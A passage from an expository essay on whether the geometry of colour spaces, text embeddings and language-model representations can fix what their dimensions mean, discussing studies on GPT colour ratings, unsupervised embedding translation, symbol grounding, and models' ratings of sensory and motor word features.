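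The same method can compare people's colour judgements with those of language models. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, asked two GPT models to rate the similarity of the 93 colours, described by their computer codes. The method correctly matched 91.4% of GPT-4's colours and 11.8% of GPT-3.5's with those of people with normal vision. It matched only 4.3% when given distances from the CIELAB colour space, although those distances correlated better with human judgements (0.71) than GPT-3.5's ratings did (0.62). So GPT-4 was not just reproducing a standard colour formula. But its ratings are answers to prompts, so they don't show that its internal vectors have the same structure.

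The philosopher Keith Allen objects to concluding from such matches that people have the same experiences. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, he points out that someone who sees red differently could see every other colour differently too, with the overall structure unchanged. Kawakita and colleagues make a weaker claim, that a matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They give language models as a reason for caution, since a match with GPT-4 doesn't show that it experiences colour.

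### Translating between embedding models

Researchers have applied the same idea to brain recordings and to text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a way to map one person's brain responses when viewing images onto another's, without using any information about which responses belong to the same image. The map can only rotate or reflect the space, so it can fit well only if the two geometries already match.

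Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program to translate between text-embedding models. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passages in common. They trained it so that translated embeddings would be hard to tell from real ones, embeddings translated there and back would return to their starting points, and similar passages would stay similar. For one pair of models, leaving out either of the last two requirements cut accuracy from 91% to about zero.

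To score a translation, they checked whether it lay closer to the right passage's embedding than to those of 8,191 other passages. It did so 82–100% of the time, depending on the models. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, scores ranged from 1% to 100%. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, scored between 0% and 72%. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy rose from 1% with 10,000 embeddings from the first model to 81% with 50,000.

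This is good evidence that different text models learn similar geometries, but weaker evidence that any intelligent system would, because all these models learned from human writing. Jha and colleagues note that earlier researchers had translated single words between languages, but typically with vocabularies that largely overlapped. The corpus of invented words is a different case, because someone who had only that corpus would first need a second space to match it with.

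### Why one of the spaces must already make sense

Jha and colleagues used their translations to extract information from embeddings of company emails. For some pairs of models, text recovered by a program revealed something about the original email in as many as 80% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o. This was possible because they knew one of the two models and could run any text through it. They also assumed that the hidden documents were in English.

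If both models were unknown, the program could still pair their points. But knowing that point 17 in one space corresponds to point 42 in the other wouldn't tell us what either point represents.

The dimensions of a conceptual space also get their names from outside its geometry. Douven and Gärdenfors point out that scientists have explained the shape of colour space by how the eye's rods and cones work. This explanation connects the space with light, but it relies on facts about eyes that can't be inferred from the distances between colours.

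Geometry alone doesn't determine what a dimension is about, but it can limit which names fit. If we already understand one space and its shape is irregular, there may be only one good way to match another space to it. What we need to understand the first space depends on what gives words and dimensions their meaning.

### Perception, role or use

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system of ungrounded symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad argued that some symbols must be connected to things through perception before any of them can have a meaning of their own. By this standard, an unnamed dimension in a text-only model has no meaning of its own, however well it ranks animals by size. The name "size" describes what the words mean to people.

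Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to one another. This fits words such as "unicorn" and "justice", which don't refer to anything we could point to. If they are right, a dimension can have a meaning before anyone names it, and naming it involves finding the human concept with the most similar role.

*Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this account. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of objects and used the vectors from which it predicted the objects' names. When people chose the odd one out among three pictures, these vectors matched their choices 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.1% for ordinary word embeddings. Disagreement between people limits any model to about 67.7%. Since the model had learned from text and the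 people had seen pictures, text evidently contains much of the structure that people use when comparing objects.

In another of their experiments, which resembles a small relabelling, they paired one description with an arbitrary symbol instead of the right word, then asked the model to name the same thing. With only this example, the model copied the symbol. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the ordinary word. Relations to other concepts can therefore override a wrong label, at least while those other concepts keep their usual labels.

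The scale that could equally stand for temperature or size is a problem for this account. Its defenders can reply that temperature and size differ once we include the rest of the language, because temperatures are related to ice and ovens, and sizes to ants and whales. This reply is plausible for a whole vocabulary, but it implies that a small set of points taken by itself has no definite meaning.

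A third approach bases a dimension's meaning on how the model uses it. A direction represents size if, for example, increasing an animal's value along it makes the model suggest keeping the animal in a barn instead of a jar. If no later step uses the direction, it has no meaning in the model. Intervention tests suit this approach well.

The relabelling argument still applies when a language model uses the dimension. If we relabelled every word going into and out of the model, its calculations would stay the same. The intervention would then make it suggest a "glorp" instead of a "trell", and we would recognise this as an effect of size only if we knew what those words meant. The argument wouldn't apply to a robot that opened its gripper wider as the value increased, because relabelling words wouldn't change how wide the gripper opened.

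### What text leaves out

If perception supplies something that text can't, models trained only on text should do worst on sensory qualities. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,442 English words. Human volunteers had rated the words on seven general dimensions, such as pleasantness, size and concreteness. Other volunteers had rated how much people experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers gave four language models nearly the same instructions, but asked how human beings experience each thing, because a model had kept replying that it had no body.

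The table shows on how many dimensions each model agreed with individual people at least about as well as people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on images | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Models clearly do best on the general dimensions, but the standard is easier to meet where people disagree. GPT-3.5 met it for emotional arousal, where its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.64, but missed it for concreteness, where the correlation was higher, at 0.71. A model that misses the standard may still have learned something.

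Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. It accounted for 26% in the comparison between Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4's correlation for concreteness was 0.93, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.5. The two models' correlations were nearly the same for arousal and for dominance (the feeling of being in control), although both had plenty of room to improve. This pattern is hard to explain by GPT-4 being better at everything.

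However, the models in each pair differ in more than their use of images, and the companies haven't published enough detail to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, which they present as further evidence that language models struggle with the finer sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so its result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images. The GPT ratings date from 2023, and current models may well do better.

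Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the especially poor results on actions. People may seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or motor concepts may depend more on having a body. If the main problem is what people write about, more detailed text could close the gap without any perception. The relabelling argument would still apply, because the models were rating English words that the researchers already understood.
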